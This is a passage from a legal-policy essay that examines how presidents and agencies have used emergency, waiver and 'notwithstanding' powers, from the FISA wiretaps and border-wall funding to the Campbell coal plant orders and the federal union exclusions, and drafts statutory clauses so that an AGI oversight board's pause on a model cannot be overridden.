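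Lower courts have since disagreed about how much weight to give such clauses. *Dead-Hand Control and “Magical Passwords”*, a post on the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s Notice & Comment blog, describes a dispute over gun-tracing records. In 2009 Congress provided that any later law exempting records from the Freedom of Information Act must cite the relevant part of that act. It then reenacted an older spending provision on gun-tracing data without the citation. In December 2020 one appeals court held that the provision did not qualify as an exemption. Three weeks later another held that it did, because Congress was not bound by its own citation rule. The second court stressed that Congress was repeating a longstanding provision and that the rule could still help courts interpret more ambiguous laws.

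The post defends these clauses on the grounds that they still let a simple majority pass a law and make members of Congress notice which law they are limiting. The clauses are also common. A search of the U.S. Code for one typical phrase, "specifically cites," found ten, including clauses that protect the secret files of the Central Intelligence Agency and the NSA. This is a good answer to the objection that such clauses are void, but it does not show that they will defeat a later law whose meaning is clear.

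For the AGI statute, the rule matters only for later laws. An exclusion clause can override the powers already in IEEPA and the Defense Production Act, because Congress may limit its earlier grants. But parts of the Defense Production Act expire unless Congress renews them. After a renewal, government lawyers could argue that the renewed provisions are a later law, and the gun-records cases suggest that courts might disagree about the effect. Each renewal should therefore repeat the exclusion for the board's orders.

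The clause should also defeat claims of permission based on a general authorization of force or a spending law for "AI-enabled defense of the power grid," because neither would clearly refer to a paused model. If Congress appropriated money to run the paused model on the grid operators' networks, the government would have a stronger claim than it had over Kosovo. A court would probably treat that as permission even without a citation, and it should, because Congress would have made the decision itself. The ARTICLE ONE Act's express-reference clause has the same limit.

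### The remaining constitutional claim

Since the 2008 amendment, a president can no longer argue that a statute that doesn't mention wiretapping authorizes it, but he can still argue that the Constitution permits the wiretaps whatever Congress has enacted. That argument would put him in the category where Jackson considered presidential power weakest. *Hamdan* makes his case harder, because the Court wrote in a footnote that the president may not disregard limits Congress has properly placed on his powers under its own war powers. The footnote does not settle which limits are proper, and no court has decided whether FISA's limits were proper in the conflict with al Qaeda.

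The Department of Justice distinguished the program from Truman's steel seizure by arguing that the NSA aimed its surveillance at the enemy, not at domestic industry. By that test, the wiretaps look like a closer parallel to an order for the military to use the paused model against the attackers' computers than to an order to run it on civilian utilities' networks. A statute that covers both orders should put them in separate sections and provide that if a court strikes down one section, the rest survives. Otherwise a president who won on the military order would claim to have also defeated the protection for civilian networks.

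The white paper also argued that FISA was too slow, an objection that a drafter can do more to address. The 1978 Act already let the Attorney General start a wiretap before applying to the court, and in 2008 Congress extended the deadline for applying to seven days. The board's statute could require members to be on call at all hours and to decide an emergency request within a few hours. A president could still object to that delay, but he would have to explain to a judge why he could not even submit a request.

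The department also raised a more extreme case, writing that FISA could not constitutionally continue to apply if an attack left Congress unable to meet. The board could also be unable to meet if the blackout cut off its members or an attack killed some of them. The statute should name alternates in advance and let a small number of them act, so that a president could not treat the lack of a quorum as ending the pause.

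## The border wall: conflicting "notwithstanding" clauses

The phrase "notwithstanding any other provision of law" makes a provision prevail over every law that conflicts with it, so it looks like the simplest protection Congress could give an AGI oversight board. But Congress also uses the phrase when it gives powers to officials, so two conflicting laws can each contain a clause overriding the other. The Homeland Security secretary has one of the broadest of these powers, and secretaries have used it since 2005 to set aside laws that would slow construction on the Mexican border. President Trump's use of military funds to pay for a border wall also led to a dispute in 2019.

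### How courts read the phrase

The leading case, *Cisneros v. Alpine Ridge Group* (1993), concerned subsidized housing. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had contracts with private landlords that adjusted rents each year by a formula. The contracts also provided that, "notwithstanding any other provisions," adjustments could not create "material differences" from the rents of similar unsubsidized apartments. When the formula pushed some rents above the market, the department held them down and landlords sued. The Supreme Court unanimously sided with the department, holding that such a clause clearly signals an intention to override conflicting provisions, so the cap took precedence over the formula.

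Appeals courts had already read the phrase literally in statutes. In *Crowley Caribbean Transport Inc v. United States* (D.C. Circuit, 1989), a shipping company argued that foreign disaster aid was only partly exempt from a law favoring American ships. The aid law applied notwithstanding any other act, and the court refused to add an exception that Congress had not written.

A "notwithstanding" clause matters only when two provisions conflict. Borel (2017), in *Interpretation of a statute*, quotes the Supreme Court's explanation that the clause "just shows which of two or more provisions prevails." A court therefore has to decide first what each law covers.

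Courts also disagree about whether the phrase covers laws that Congress passes afterward. The judges in *Crowley* cited an earlier case in which their court had applied a National Guard law's notwithstanding clause to a later labor law. But *Winters v. Ridley*, a District of Columbia case about parole for murder, describes a ruling that limited a similar clause to "law existing at the time."

If both laws contain a "notwithstanding" clause, each overrides the other when read literally, so judges have to rely on general rules of interpretation. Under one rule, specific language "ordinarily" prevails over general language, though the Congressional Research Service (2006) warns that any such rule yields when the context indicates otherwise. Under another, the later law prevails. Judges are also reluctant to find that Congress repealed a law without mentioning it, so they try to give effect to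 both.

### Military money for the wall

For 2019, Trump asked Congress for $5.7 billion to build the wall and got $1.375 billion for fencing in the Rio Grande Valley of Texas. He signed the spending law on February 15, declared the border emergency the same day, and announced he would add about $6 billion of military money.

Of this, $3.6 billion depended on the emergency. In an emergency that requires the armed forces, section 2808 of the military code lets the defense secretary carry out military construction "without regard to any other provision of law," which works as a notwithstanding clause. The Pentagon took the money from 127 construction projects that Congress had approved, including schools for military families.

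The other $2.5 billion did not require an emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Stays Injunction* explains that Trump relied on sections 8005 and 9002 of the Pentagon's 2019 spending law, which let the Pentagon move money between its accounts. Officials moved the money into an account for fighting drug trafficking, which could pay for fences along smuggling routes. In February 2020 they moved another $3.8 billion similarly. If Congress had overridden Trump's veto and ended the emergency, it would have cut off the $3.6 billion but not the $6.3 billion in transfers.

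The emergency money brought a specific law into conflict with a sweeping clause. In October 2019 Judge David Briones, in Texas, ruled that the $1.375 billion was Congress's specific decision on wall spending and that it prevailed over the general construction power. An appeals court reversed him in December 2020 because El Paso County, which had sued, lacked standing, so it did not decide which law prevailed.

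In October 2020 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against the government by two votes to one, for different reasons. Section 2808 covers only military construction that is necessary to support the armed forces, and the majority held that the wall was neither military construction nor necessary for that purpose. The Pentagon had assigned the border land to Fort Bliss, an army base in Texas, so that the wall would count as construction on a military installation. The words "without regard to any other provision of law" could not make a civilian barrier a military project.

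The board could use the same argument in the blackout example. If the president cited a power that applied notwithstanding any other law, the board should first argue that the power never covered switching on an AI model.

### Limits without a plaintiff

Section 8005 let the Pentagon transfer money only for "unforeseen military requirements," and never for an item that Congress had denied. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, and the Southern Border Communities Coalition argued that the transfers broke both limits. Judge Haywood Gilliam agreed and permanently blocked the $2.5 billion on June 28, 2019. He held that the groups needed no special right of action to ask for a court order, according to Ballotpedia's *U.S. Supreme Court allows Pentagon to fund wall on U.S. border*.

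Four weeks later the Supreme Court suspended his order by five votes to four in *Trump v. Sierra Club* (2019). The majority gave only one reason, that the government had made a sufficient showing that the groups had "no cause of action" to enforce section 8005. The government had argued that Congress wrote the section to protect its own control of military spending, and that it gave no rights to people who hiked near the border. The groups were injured by the loss of land their members used, but on this view that did not entitle them to bring this claim.

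Howe (2019) reported the challengers' warning that once construction began, "there will be no turning back." No other justice joined Justice Stephen Breyer's proposed compromise, which would have let the government sign contracts but not build.

The Ninth Circuit then ruled for the challengers in June 2020, again two to one. The majority held that the need was not unforeseen, since Trump had demanded a wall for years, and that Congress had refused the money. It also held that the groups could sue because they were enforcing the Constitution's rule that only Congress may authorize spending. The ruling did not immediately stop construction, because the Supreme Court's stay remained in force. The groups asked the justices to lift the stay that July, according to SCOTUSblog's *Trump v. Sierra Club* docket, and lost five to four. Breyer worried in dissent that the stay would in effect decide the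 case.

The House of Representatives had also sued over the money. A trial judge dismissed the suit for lack of standing, but in September 2020 an appeals court in Washington held that the House could sue to protect its constitutional power over spending.

President Biden paused construction when he took office. The Supreme Court had agreed to hear the case on the transfers, but it canceled the argument and in July 2021 set aside the Ninth Circuit's June judgment. That October it also set aside the ruling in the House's favor. The Sierra Club, the coalition and a group of states settled with the government in 2023, winning measures such as openings in the wall for wildlife. The Supreme Court never decided whether the transfers were legal, and the wall built with the transferred money stayed up.

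Better wording in section 8005 would not have changed the outcome in 2019, because the justices doubted that the plaintiffs had the right to enforce it. An AGI statute might forbid officials to spend federal money on running a paused model. Government lawyers would call enforcement of that ban a matter between the executive and Congress, so the board's right to sue should expressly cover spending limits. Congress should give the same right to the operators and customers of any network on which the model would run, in case a president replaces the board's members with people who will not sue.

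### The power to waive laws

A 1996 immigration law let the Attorney General waive two environmental statutes to build border barriers. Congress widened the power in the *REAL ID Act of 2005*, part of an emergency spending law. The act lets the Homeland Security secretary, "notwithstanding any other provision of law," waive "all legal requirements" that the secretary, in "sole discretion," finds necessary for building barriers quickly. Opponents have 60 days to sue and may raise only constitutional claims. If they lose, they can appeal only by asking the Supreme Court to take the case.

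Administrations of both parties have used the waiver power, including Biden's in 2023. It does not depend on a declared emergency. The Federal Register's *Determination Pursuant to Section 102* (2025) records a waiver that took effect on October 15, 2025, and AILA's *DHS Notice of Determination of Waiver for Construction of Border Wall* (2025) records another on December 30 for the Del Rio area of Texas. *Application for a Stay of the Injunction* (Sauer, 2026), the government's request to the Supreme Court, describes three more in 2026 for the Big Bend region, covering more than 300 miles of border. Money was no longer an obstacle, since the 2025 budget law had provided $46.5 billion for barriers, according to *Ketanji Brown Jackson breaks with SCOTUS on Big Bend border wall build* (Silverman, 2026).

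In the first Big Bend notice, the Department of Homeland Security's *Determination Pursuant to Section 102* (2026), then-Secretary Kristi Noem used these words to waive more than two dozen statutes, along with every federal or state rule "related to the subject of" them. The waived statutes included the Administrative Procedure Act, under which people normally sue federal agencies, and a 2009 law protecting fossils, passed four years after Congress widened the waiver power. The department therefore reads the power as covering laws that did not exist when Congress granted it. An AGI statute enacted next year would not be safe from an older waiver power merely because it came later.

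The department can also issue a waiver in the middle of a lawsuit. In June 2026 a development agency in Presidio, Texas, fearing deadly flooding, sued under the Rivers and Harbors Act of 1899, which requires the Army Corps of Engineers to approve major changes to a levee. The act was not on Noem's list, but two weeks later the new secretary, Markwayne Mullin, added it, according to CityNews' *Trump admin responds to border wall lawsuit by waiving a law* (2026). Judge Reggie Walton ruled on August 2 that the new waiver "defeats any claim" under the act, according to Marfa Public Radio's *Judge declines to block Big Bend area border wall* (2026). Opponents of construction in Big Bend National Park argue that Mullin waived several sections of the law on the park but missed the one that puts the National Park Service in charge of it. He could presumably waive that section with another notice.

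Courts have also consistently rejected the constitutional argument that Congress may not give one official the power to set aside its laws. Mehta (2026) reported the latest such ruling, on 41 miles of wall in Arizona, in *Ariz. Judge Says Border Wall Waiver Is Not Unconstitutional*.

In October 2026 a Texas judge took a different approach and blocked the department's waivers, holding that waivers so sweeping needed clearer authorization under the major questions doctrine. The secretary may build only in areas of "high illegal entry," and the department had cited 89,000 arrests over five years in the Big Bend area. But arrests there had fallen to 3,096 in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Texas Public Radio's *DHS waives environmental laws for border barriers and roads* (2026), and the judge noted that other parts of the border had far more. He thought the limit on lawsuits allowed the claim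 because he regarded the doctrine as constitutional.

The Supreme Court suspended the judge's order on November 9 in *Mullin v. Friends of the Ruidosa Church* (2026), with only Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson noting a dissent. The Court wrote that an official who exceeds a statute does not violate the Constitution for that reason alone, so the judge probably had no power to hear the claim. The importers who challenged the tariffs had faced no such limit and could argue that the president had exceeded the statute.

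The Court also weighed the harm on each side. The government was losing nearly half a million dollars a day, and the justices reasoned that Congress, by allowing waivers of conservation laws, had already chosen fast construction over the damage the challengers feared. A drafter could use the same reasoning to protect the board by declaring in the AGI statute that deploying a paused model is an irreparable injury that outweighs the cost of delay. A judge deciding whether to suspend an order in the board's favor would then start from Congress's judgment about which harm is greater.

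### The board's clause against a later waiver

Suppose that Congress enacts the AGI statute in 2027 with this clause:

> Notwithstanding any other provision of law, no person may put into use a system that the Board has paused.

In 2029, after the blackout, it adds a paragraph to an emergency spending bill:

> Notwithstanding any other provision of law, the Secretary of Energy may waive all legal requirements that the Secretary, in the Secretary's sole discretion, determines necessary to restore electric service.

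The secretary waives the board's pause and the company switches on the model. The waiver would probably prevail.

The board's best argument would be that its clause is more specific, since it deals only with paused AI systems while the waiver law covers everything from zoning to truck permits. The Supreme Court wrote in *Morton v. Mancari* (1974) that a general law does not normally nullify a specific one, whichever came first, unless there is a clear intention to the contrary. But the waiver law's phrase "all legal requirements" expresses that intention. The Endangered Species Act is much more specific about ocelots than the border law is, and it has still been waived.

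The order in which Congress passed the laws also favors the secretary. The 2029 clause plainly covers the AGI statute, which was already in force. The National Guard and parole cases disagree on whether a clause like the 2027 one covers laws passed later. The secretary might not need to win that argument, because the waiver could apply to the board's notwithstanding clause itself, which would remove the conflict.

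Adding words such as "now or hereafter enacted" to the 2027 clause would help only a little. An express-reference clause would do more:

> No other law, whenever enacted, permits any person to waive this section or to put a paused system into use, unless that law refers to this section by number. The words "notwithstanding any other provision of law" are not such a reference.

Congress has limited the effect of this phrase before. A 1989 law on aid to Poland and Hungary, codified in the U.S. Code's *Relation of provisions of this chapter to certain provisions of appropriations acts* (1989), provided that the phrase in the annual foreign-aid spending acts would not override the law's own conditions, with one exception.

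The Social Security Act offers better evidence that such rules influence later drafters. Section 207 protects benefits from creditors, and since 1983 it has provided that other laws can limit that protection only "by express reference to this section." When Congress strengthened the collection of criminal fines in 1996, it let the government seize property notwithstanding any other federal law, and added "including section 207 of the Social Security Act." The drafters evidently doubted that the general phrase was enough.

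If the 2027 statute had an express-reference clause, the secretary would probably lose, because the 2029 paragraph mentions neither the board nor AI and so does not clearly release paused models.

The board would still need a court that could hear its case. It would be claiming that the secretary had exceeded a statute. The justices would not allow that kind of claim in the Big Bend case, and the 2029 paragraph might bar it too if it copied the border law's limit on lawsuits. The express-reference clause should therefore protect the board's right to sue as well as its pause orders. It would protect the right to sue less reliably, since a court could decide that a ban on all nonconstitutional claims was clear enough to block the board's suit without naming the board.

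## The Campbell power plant: ninety-day emergency orders renewed in series

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Secretary of Energy order companies to generate and deliver electricity in an emergency. Since 2015, many of these orders have had to expire after 90 days, but the Energy Department can renew them. Between May 2025 and November 2026 it issued seven orders in a row to keep the Campbell coal plant in Michigan open, and an appeals court struck down the first more than a year after it had expired. An AGI statute that let a president override the oversight board for 90 days at a time could likewise allow repeated renewals, with courts ruling on an override long after it had expired.

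### What the Secretary can order

The Secretary may use section 202(c) during a war, or after determining that an emergency exists because of a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, generating facilities, fuel or water, or "other causes." The Department of Energy's *DOE's Use of Federal Power Act Emergency Authority* lists what an order can require: temporary connections between facilities, and the generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity. These all concern electric power, so the Secretary could not use the section to make a company switch on an AI model.

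The Energy Secretary's own determination is enough to issue a section 202(c) order, with or without notice or a hearing, as National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE* explains. No presidential declaration is needed, although President Trump declared a national energy emergency in January 2025 and that April told the department to use section 202(c) to keep power plants from closing. If Congress ended that emergency, the Michigan orders would stand. The ARTICLE ONE Act's 30-day limit would not affect them either.

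The 90-day limit came from a conflict between two laws. A company could break pollution rules by obeying an order to run an old plant. In 2015 Congress exempted companies from environmental penalties for actions they had to take under an order, and in return it limited any order that might conflict with environmental law to 90 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* notes that the department may renew such an order for 90 days at a time for as long as it deems this necessary to meet the emergency. It must consult the federal agency that handles the environmental issue, according to the copy of the law on CustomsMobile, but that agency cannot stop the renewal. An order that conflicts with no environmental law has no fixed time limit.

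For decades the department needed few renewals because it rarely used the power. The Congressional Research Service (2025) cites a count of 29 uses before 2000, 22 of them connected with World War II. The shortest order it found covered four hours on each of two days during a Texas heat wave in 2023. According to National Law Review, the department issued 21 orders from 1977 to 2024, each in response to a short-term crisis such as a hurricane or extreme cold. The department has issued 61 in the last two years.

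### Seven orders for one plant

Consumers Energy planned to close its J.H. Campbell plant, on the shore of Lake Michigan in West Olive, on May 31, 2025, and replace its output with other sources. The Michigan Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator, approved the plan after a public review. So did the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid across 15 states. State officials expected the plan to save customers nearly $600 million.

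On May 23, eight days before the closure, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered MISO and the company to keep the plant available for 90 days. Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, complained that he had ignored the state and federal regulators who had already approved the closure. The Federal Power Act leaves the states to decide which plants to build and close, and section 202(c) is the department's only direct authority over generation.

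Wright issued a second order in August 2025, a third in November, and three more in February, May and August 2026. He signed the seventh on November 13, 2026, a day before the sixth expired. It runs until February 12, 2027, according to Michigan Public's *New federal order keeping Michigan coal plant open cites winter storms* (2026). Together the seven orders cover 630 days.

The Vanguard USA's *DOE Orders Campbell Coal Plant Kept Available Into 2027* reports that the orders had cost Consumers Energy $259 million by June 30, 2026, after subtracting $239 million in revenue from MISO. By November the company put its spending above $300 million, according to Walton's *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (2026). It wants to recover the money from customers in 11 states, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has yet to decide whether it can. The Environmental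 Defense Fund told Grist, in *A federal judge just told Trump there's no ‘emergency'*, that the plant had emitted 2,000 tons of sulfur dioxide and 1,000 tons of nitrogen oxides between its planned closing date and the end of June.

Campbell is one of seven plants the department has kept open in this way. The others include oil and gas units at Eddystone in Pennsylvania and the Stanton plant in Florida. Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026) counts more than 40 orders and extensions since May 2025 to delay retirements. The Sierra Club estimates that orders in six states have cost customers more than $600 million, more than half of it from Campbell, according to CBS News' *Defying court order, Energy Department forces Michigan coal plant to stay open*.

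### Whether a foreseen shortage is an emergency

The department argues parts of the Midwest do not have enough power plants. Demand is rising, partly because of data centers, while the region relies more on wind and solar power, which depend on the weather. In the seventh order, it also cited a report by federal and industry reliability bodies on the severe cold of early 2026. Wright says keeping coal plants available "has prevented blackouts and likely saved lives," according to FOX 17's *Energy Department orders Michigan coal plant to remain available*. At the oral argument in May 2026, the government's lawyer said the Secretary need not wait for a blackout to act, and that the law lets him decide whether immediate action is necessary.

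The challengers, who include Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and several environmental groups, replied that the department was using an emergency power to replace years of planning. They argued that Campbell's closure had been known about for years, and that the state and MISO had reviewed whether the region could do without the plant. The environmental groups added that there was no evidence the plant had ever prevented an outage. The department's regulations also define an emergency as an "unexpected" shortage of supply. When it adopted them, the department said that section 202(c) was not a substitute for prudent utility planning.

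On September 11, 2026, a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled unanimously for the challengers in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that section 202(c) applies when the department identifies a risk of substantial harm from inadequate supply that calls for immediate action by the department "in particular," not by the states. She relied partly on the order of the provisions in the Act. The first encourages voluntary cooperation between utilities, the second allows federal orders that a state or utility requests, and section 202(c) comes last.

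The department gave two reasons for the first order, and both failed this test. It first warned of possible shortfalls in the summer of 2025. But the reliability assessment it cited also found that MISO had adequate resources for peak demand, and the court held that the "mere possibility" of a shortfall was not enough. When the challengers asked the department to reconsider, it added that most regions would face unacceptable risks within five years. The judges thought this was even further from an emergency, because states and grid operators deal with such risks through ordinary planning.

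Under the ruling, a foreseen danger can still be an emergency. The court gave the example of a decaying nuclear plant that will cause a serious outage in three years unless someone acts now. The department could step in if it had reason to believe that the state could not or would not act in time. This test is better than requiring surprise, because a government that ignores a warning for years may still face a real emergency.

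Section 202(c) applies when the Secretary "determines that an emergency exists," but the court also refused to treat his judgment as final and decided for itself what "emergency" means. Benesch connects this to a 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended deference to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. The government would have had a stronger argument if Congress had left the finding to the Secretary's "sole discretion," as it did in the border waiver law. An AGI statute should therefore define "emergency" and have a judge decide afresh whether the facts meet the definition.

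In the blackout example, the definition would do little to help the board on the first night, because a foreign attack that has cut power to several states is an emergency however the term is defined. It would matter on day 91, when the power is back and the president wants to keep the model running in case the attackers return.

The court's test needs one change before a drafter borrows it. Pillard described section 202(c) as a power for cases in which states and utilities are "unable or unwilling to respond." Government lawyers would argue that a board refusing to lift its pause is unwilling to respond. The AGI statute should provide that a refusal counts as a decision, and that an override is available only if the board cannot convene or misses its deadline.

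### A new challenge for every order

The challengers' difficulty was timing. They avoided the problem that defeated the opponents of the wiretaps and the border wall, because the Federal Power Act provides for court review and the panel decided the merits.

Before suing, the challengers had to ask the department to reconsider. They did so in June 2025, the department let its deadline pass, and they went to court in July. The first order expired in August, and the department published its answer to their objections in September. It took even longer to answer objections to the second order, which expired in November 2025. The Department of Energy's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026), which gave that answer, is dated January 21.

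Each renewal was legally a new order, so challenging each one required a new request and a new petition. Michigan challenged the second order in court in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Michigan Challenges Energy Department Power Plant Shutdown Delay* (2025), and later filed requests of about 90 pages each against the fourth and fifth. Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026) reports that the court put the later petitions on hold until it had decided the first. This avoided repeated arguments over the same points, but the panel did not hear the case until May 15, 2026, three days before the fourth order expired, and it ruled while the sixth was in effect.

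The challengers had asked the court to stop the department from renewing the orders, according to E&E News' *Judges question coal plant emergency orders*. The panel vacated only the first order. It reasoned that doing so would not be disruptive because the order had already expired, National Law Review reports.

Two months later Wright issued the seventh order, and CBS News described him as defying the court. The order did go against the court's reasoning, but the court had not ruled on any order after the first. The department had also asked the full court to rehear the case, which normally delays an appeals ruling from taking effect. And because the department cited the winter storms, it can argue that new facts support the seventh order. A group of states led by West Virginia supported the rehearing request, arguing that the panel had limited the department's powers "at a hard moment for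 the grid," as Lotshaw (2026) reported in *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*.

The court refused on December 4, according to *DC Circ. Stands By Wipeout Of Energy Dept. Coal Plant Order* (Goldberg, 2026). The government has 90 days, until early March 2027, to ask the Supreme Court to take the case. The seventh order expires before then, so Wright may have to decide whether to issue an eighth while the dispute is still open. Challengers can now cite the September ruling against every later order, though they still have to file against each one.

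Consumers Energy did not challenge the orders. It joined the case to protect its right to recover costs. Section 202(c) shields what a company does to comply, even if a court later sets the order aside. An AI developer with a paused model would have even less reason to object to an override, because it would probably want to deploy the model.

### A limit on the total

Congress limited the length of each order but not the number. The same official who issues an order decides whether to renew it, much as presidents extend national emergencies each year by issuing a short notice. A shorter limit would not have helped, because Wright could have covered the same 630 days with 21 orders of 30 days each.

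Requiring fresh evidence for each renewal, as the FRONTIER Act does, would not have helped much either. An energy secretary can always find a new fact because the weather and the electricity market change constantly, and an official watching for cyberattacks could do the same.

There is a reasonable case for renewals. The Congressional Research Service found that some emergencies under section 202(c) had lasted more than a year, and a rigid cap might have cut off power that people still needed. It would be safer to let an order continue only if somebody other than the issuing official agrees. For a power plant, that could be the state regulator. For a paused AI model it should be the oversight board. If Congress allowed emergency releases at all, the clause might read:

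> An emergency order that releases a paused system expires 72 hours after it takes effect. Unless the Board consents, no official may renew or replace the order, or issue another order releasing the same system under any law. A modified version or copy of a system counts as the same system.

The limit applies to the model rather than the emergency, which avoids the weakness in the ARTICLE ONE Act's bar on redeclaring an emergency. The last sentence of the clause prevents a company from retraining the model slightly and releasing it under a new name.

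The president could still ask Congress to extend an order if the board refused. That would be slow, and in a long crisis the board might be wrong to refuse. But the longer an override lasts, the harder it becomes to end. The D.C. Circuit warned that keeping Campbell open distorts the prices that would otherwise encourage companies to build replacements, so each renewal could help create the shortage that justifies the next. Grid operators who relied on the paused model for months might similarly stop maintaining their other defenses, then tell the president they could not manage without it.

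The statute should also address the delay in court. The board should be able to sue immediately, without first asking the president to reconsider. Its lawsuit should cover every later order that releases the same model and continue after an order expires. A judge who finds one order unlawful should have express power to block the next one in advance.

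## The federal labor law's national-security exception

The D.C. Circuit refused to defer to the Energy Secretary over the Campbell plant, but judges have been much more cautious when a statute refers to national security and the president makes the finding. In March 2025, President Trump used a national-security exception in federal labor law to end bargaining rights for about three quarters of unionized federal workers. Twenty months later, no appeals court appears to have issued a final decision on whether the exception allows this.

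### What Congress let the president exclude

Federal employees have had some right to unionize since 1962, and Congress wrote that right into law in 1978 with the Federal Service Labor-Management Relations Statute. The statute declares that collective bargaining in the civil service is in the public interest. The independent Federal Labor Relations Authority (FLRA) administers the statute.

Congress excluded a few agencies from the federal labor law by name, including the FBI and the CIA. Section 7103(b)(1) also lets the president exclude "any agency or subdivision" after determining that it has intelligence, investigative or national security work as "a primary function" and that the law cannot be applied there consistently with "national security requirements and considerations." The section does not require the president to consult the Federal Labor Relations Authority (FLRA) or set an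 end date for the exclusion.

President Carter was the first to use the power, in *Executive Order 12171* (1979). He repeated the two determinations almost word for word and then listed the offices he excluded, such as the Defense Intelligence Agency. Every later president except Biden has added to the list.

In 1989 the D.C. Circuit upheld an order by President Reagan that excluded parts of the Marshals Service from the labor law. The unions argued that marshals did not do national security work. The court applied a presumption of regularity, under which judges assume that an official has acted properly unless clear evidence shows otherwise. It also held that the president did not have to write his findings into the order.

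### The 2025 order

Trump's order, the White House's *Exclusions from Federal Labor-Management Relations Programs*, made the same two determinations in two sentences, this time for about 40 agencies and subdivisions. They included the Departments of State, Justice and Veterans Affairs, the Environmental Protection Agency, and nearly all of Defense, Energy and the Treasury. The order also covered the Food and Drug Administration, the Bureau of Land Management and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which is the existing body most like an AGI oversight board. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Exclusions from the Federal Service Labor-Management Relations Statutes* (2026) notes that the order does not describe how these offices do security work. Raymond reported for Reuters that it affected about 75 percent of the roughly one million federal workers represented by unions.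 A second order in August 2025 added NASA, the National Weather Service and others.

The White House gave its reasons in a fact sheet, which FEDweek reproduced. The administration argued that unions were obstructing agencies with security missions, and that some had "declared war on President Trump's agenda." Its evidence included 70 grievances that Veterans Affairs unions had filed against Trump's policies. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets rules for the federal workforce, complained that union contracts made it harder to dismiss poor performers, end remote work and carry out layoffs. Managers at almost any agency could make OPM's complaints, whether or not their work involved security.

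### Why the appeals courts let it proceed

Judge Paul Friedman blocked the order on April 25, 2025, in a case that the National Treasury Employees Union (NTEU) brought in Washington. He found clear evidence against the presumption of regularity. The order conflicted with Congress's finding that bargaining serves the public, the fact sheet suggested retaliation, and OPM's memo suggested that the administration was pursuing unrelated policies.

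Three weeks later the D.C. Circuit suspended his ruling by two votes to one. The majority thought the union's losses were speculative, partly because OPM had told agencies not to end contracts until the litigation ended. Judge J. Michelle Childs dissented, finding only "vague assertions" of harm to security.

In February 2026 OPM told agencies to go ahead and end the contracts. FedScoop's *Federal union projects to lose ‘tens of thousands’ of members* reports that nine had done so by April, and that they employed about half the workers NTEU had represented. If a court relies on a similar assurance about a paused AI model, such as a promise that nobody will connect the model to the grid before a hearing, it should put the assurance into a binding order.

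The diplomats' union seemed to have a stronger textual argument. The Foreign Service has its own labor law, which lets the president exclude "any subdivision" of a department. The union argued that Trump had effectively repealed the law by excluding every subdivision that employed its members. A trial judge agreed that he had probably exceeded his authority, but the D.C. Circuit suspended that ruling too. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2025 edition of the same note, the panel required the union to show that the president had violated a "clear and specific statutory mandate" and that his reading of the statute was "utterly unreasonable." Review had to be "exceedingly deferential" because the president's discretion concerned national security.

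In California, Judge James Donato blocked the order on the different ground that Trump had probably retaliated against six unions for suing and criticizing him. The Ninth Circuit reversed Donato in *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026). The judges assumed that the unions had made an initial case of retaliation, but held that Trump would have issued the order anyway because of his security concerns. They read the same fact sheet as Friedman and drew the opposite conclusion, giving the president "some measure of deference." They did not decide whether Trump had exceeded section 7103(b)(1). After the case returned to the trial court, the government asked the judge in November to dismiss it, according to Brill (2026), *Trump Allowed To Ban Federal Unions, Administration Argues*.

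Some rulings for the unions have lasted longer. Injunctions in two other Washington cases were still in force in March 2026. In one of them, the judge wrote that the president may have forfeited the presumption of regularity within six months of taking office. A Connecticut judge, Vernon Oliver, ordered the Bureau of Prisons to restore its union contract without ruling on the president's order, according to CBS News' *Judge orders Bureau of Prisons to restore its union's collective bargaining agreement*. The bureau had kept the contract for six months after the president's order. Its director then ended it, making remarks that suggested security was not the reason. Oliver could review the director's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, which does not apply to the president.

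The government also argued that the unions should have gone to the FLRA first. But the order had removed their members from the statute that the FLRA administers, and the FLRA has regularly held that it cannot hear cases about excluded agencies. The Ninth Circuit therefore let the unions sue in an ordinary court. The D.C. Circuit seemed more sympathetic to the government at a hearing in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Strips Federal Worker Union Rights as Legal Fights Drag On*. In September 2026, NTEU cited a new FLRA decision as further proof that it could not get a remedy there (Wagner 2026, *FLRA ruling puts ball back in courts' court on Trump's union EOs*).

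### The House vote and the Senate

In December 2025 the House passed the Protect America's Workforce Act, H.R. 2550, which would restore the bargaining rights. Supporters had forced the vote with a discharge petition, which brings a bill to the floor once a majority of members sign it. Twenty Republicans voted for it with the Democrats, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Union Ban Tests Presidential Power Before DC Circuit*.

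Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland has led the effort in the Senate. WTOP News' *Senate bill seeks to restore federal workers collective bargaining rights* (2026) reports that he called the national-security justification a "sham" at a rally in January, citing environmental staff who work on the Chesapeake Bay. The Senate does not appear to have voted on the bill. Wagner's *Union renews call for lawmakers to override Trump’s anti-union EO* (2026) reports that the Senate also removed a provision from the 2025 defense policy bill that would have halted the order at the Pentagon.

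If the Senate passed the bill, Trump could veto it, as he did the border resolutions in 2019, and the House majority was well short of the two thirds needed to override a veto. An exception like this is therefore easier to create than to narrow.

### Whether Congress got what it wrote

The government has a serious argument that Trump used the power as Congress wrote it. Congress wrote "the President determines" and set no limit on how many agencies he could exclude, though it could have given the decision to the FLRA or listed every excluded agency itself. The White House's *Presidential National Security Authority and the Federal Workforce* (2002) pointed out that presidents had held this power since 1962, so Congress knew what it was preserving. The majority that suspended Friedman's ruling wrote that the statute "expressly recognizes" the president's expertise in national security.

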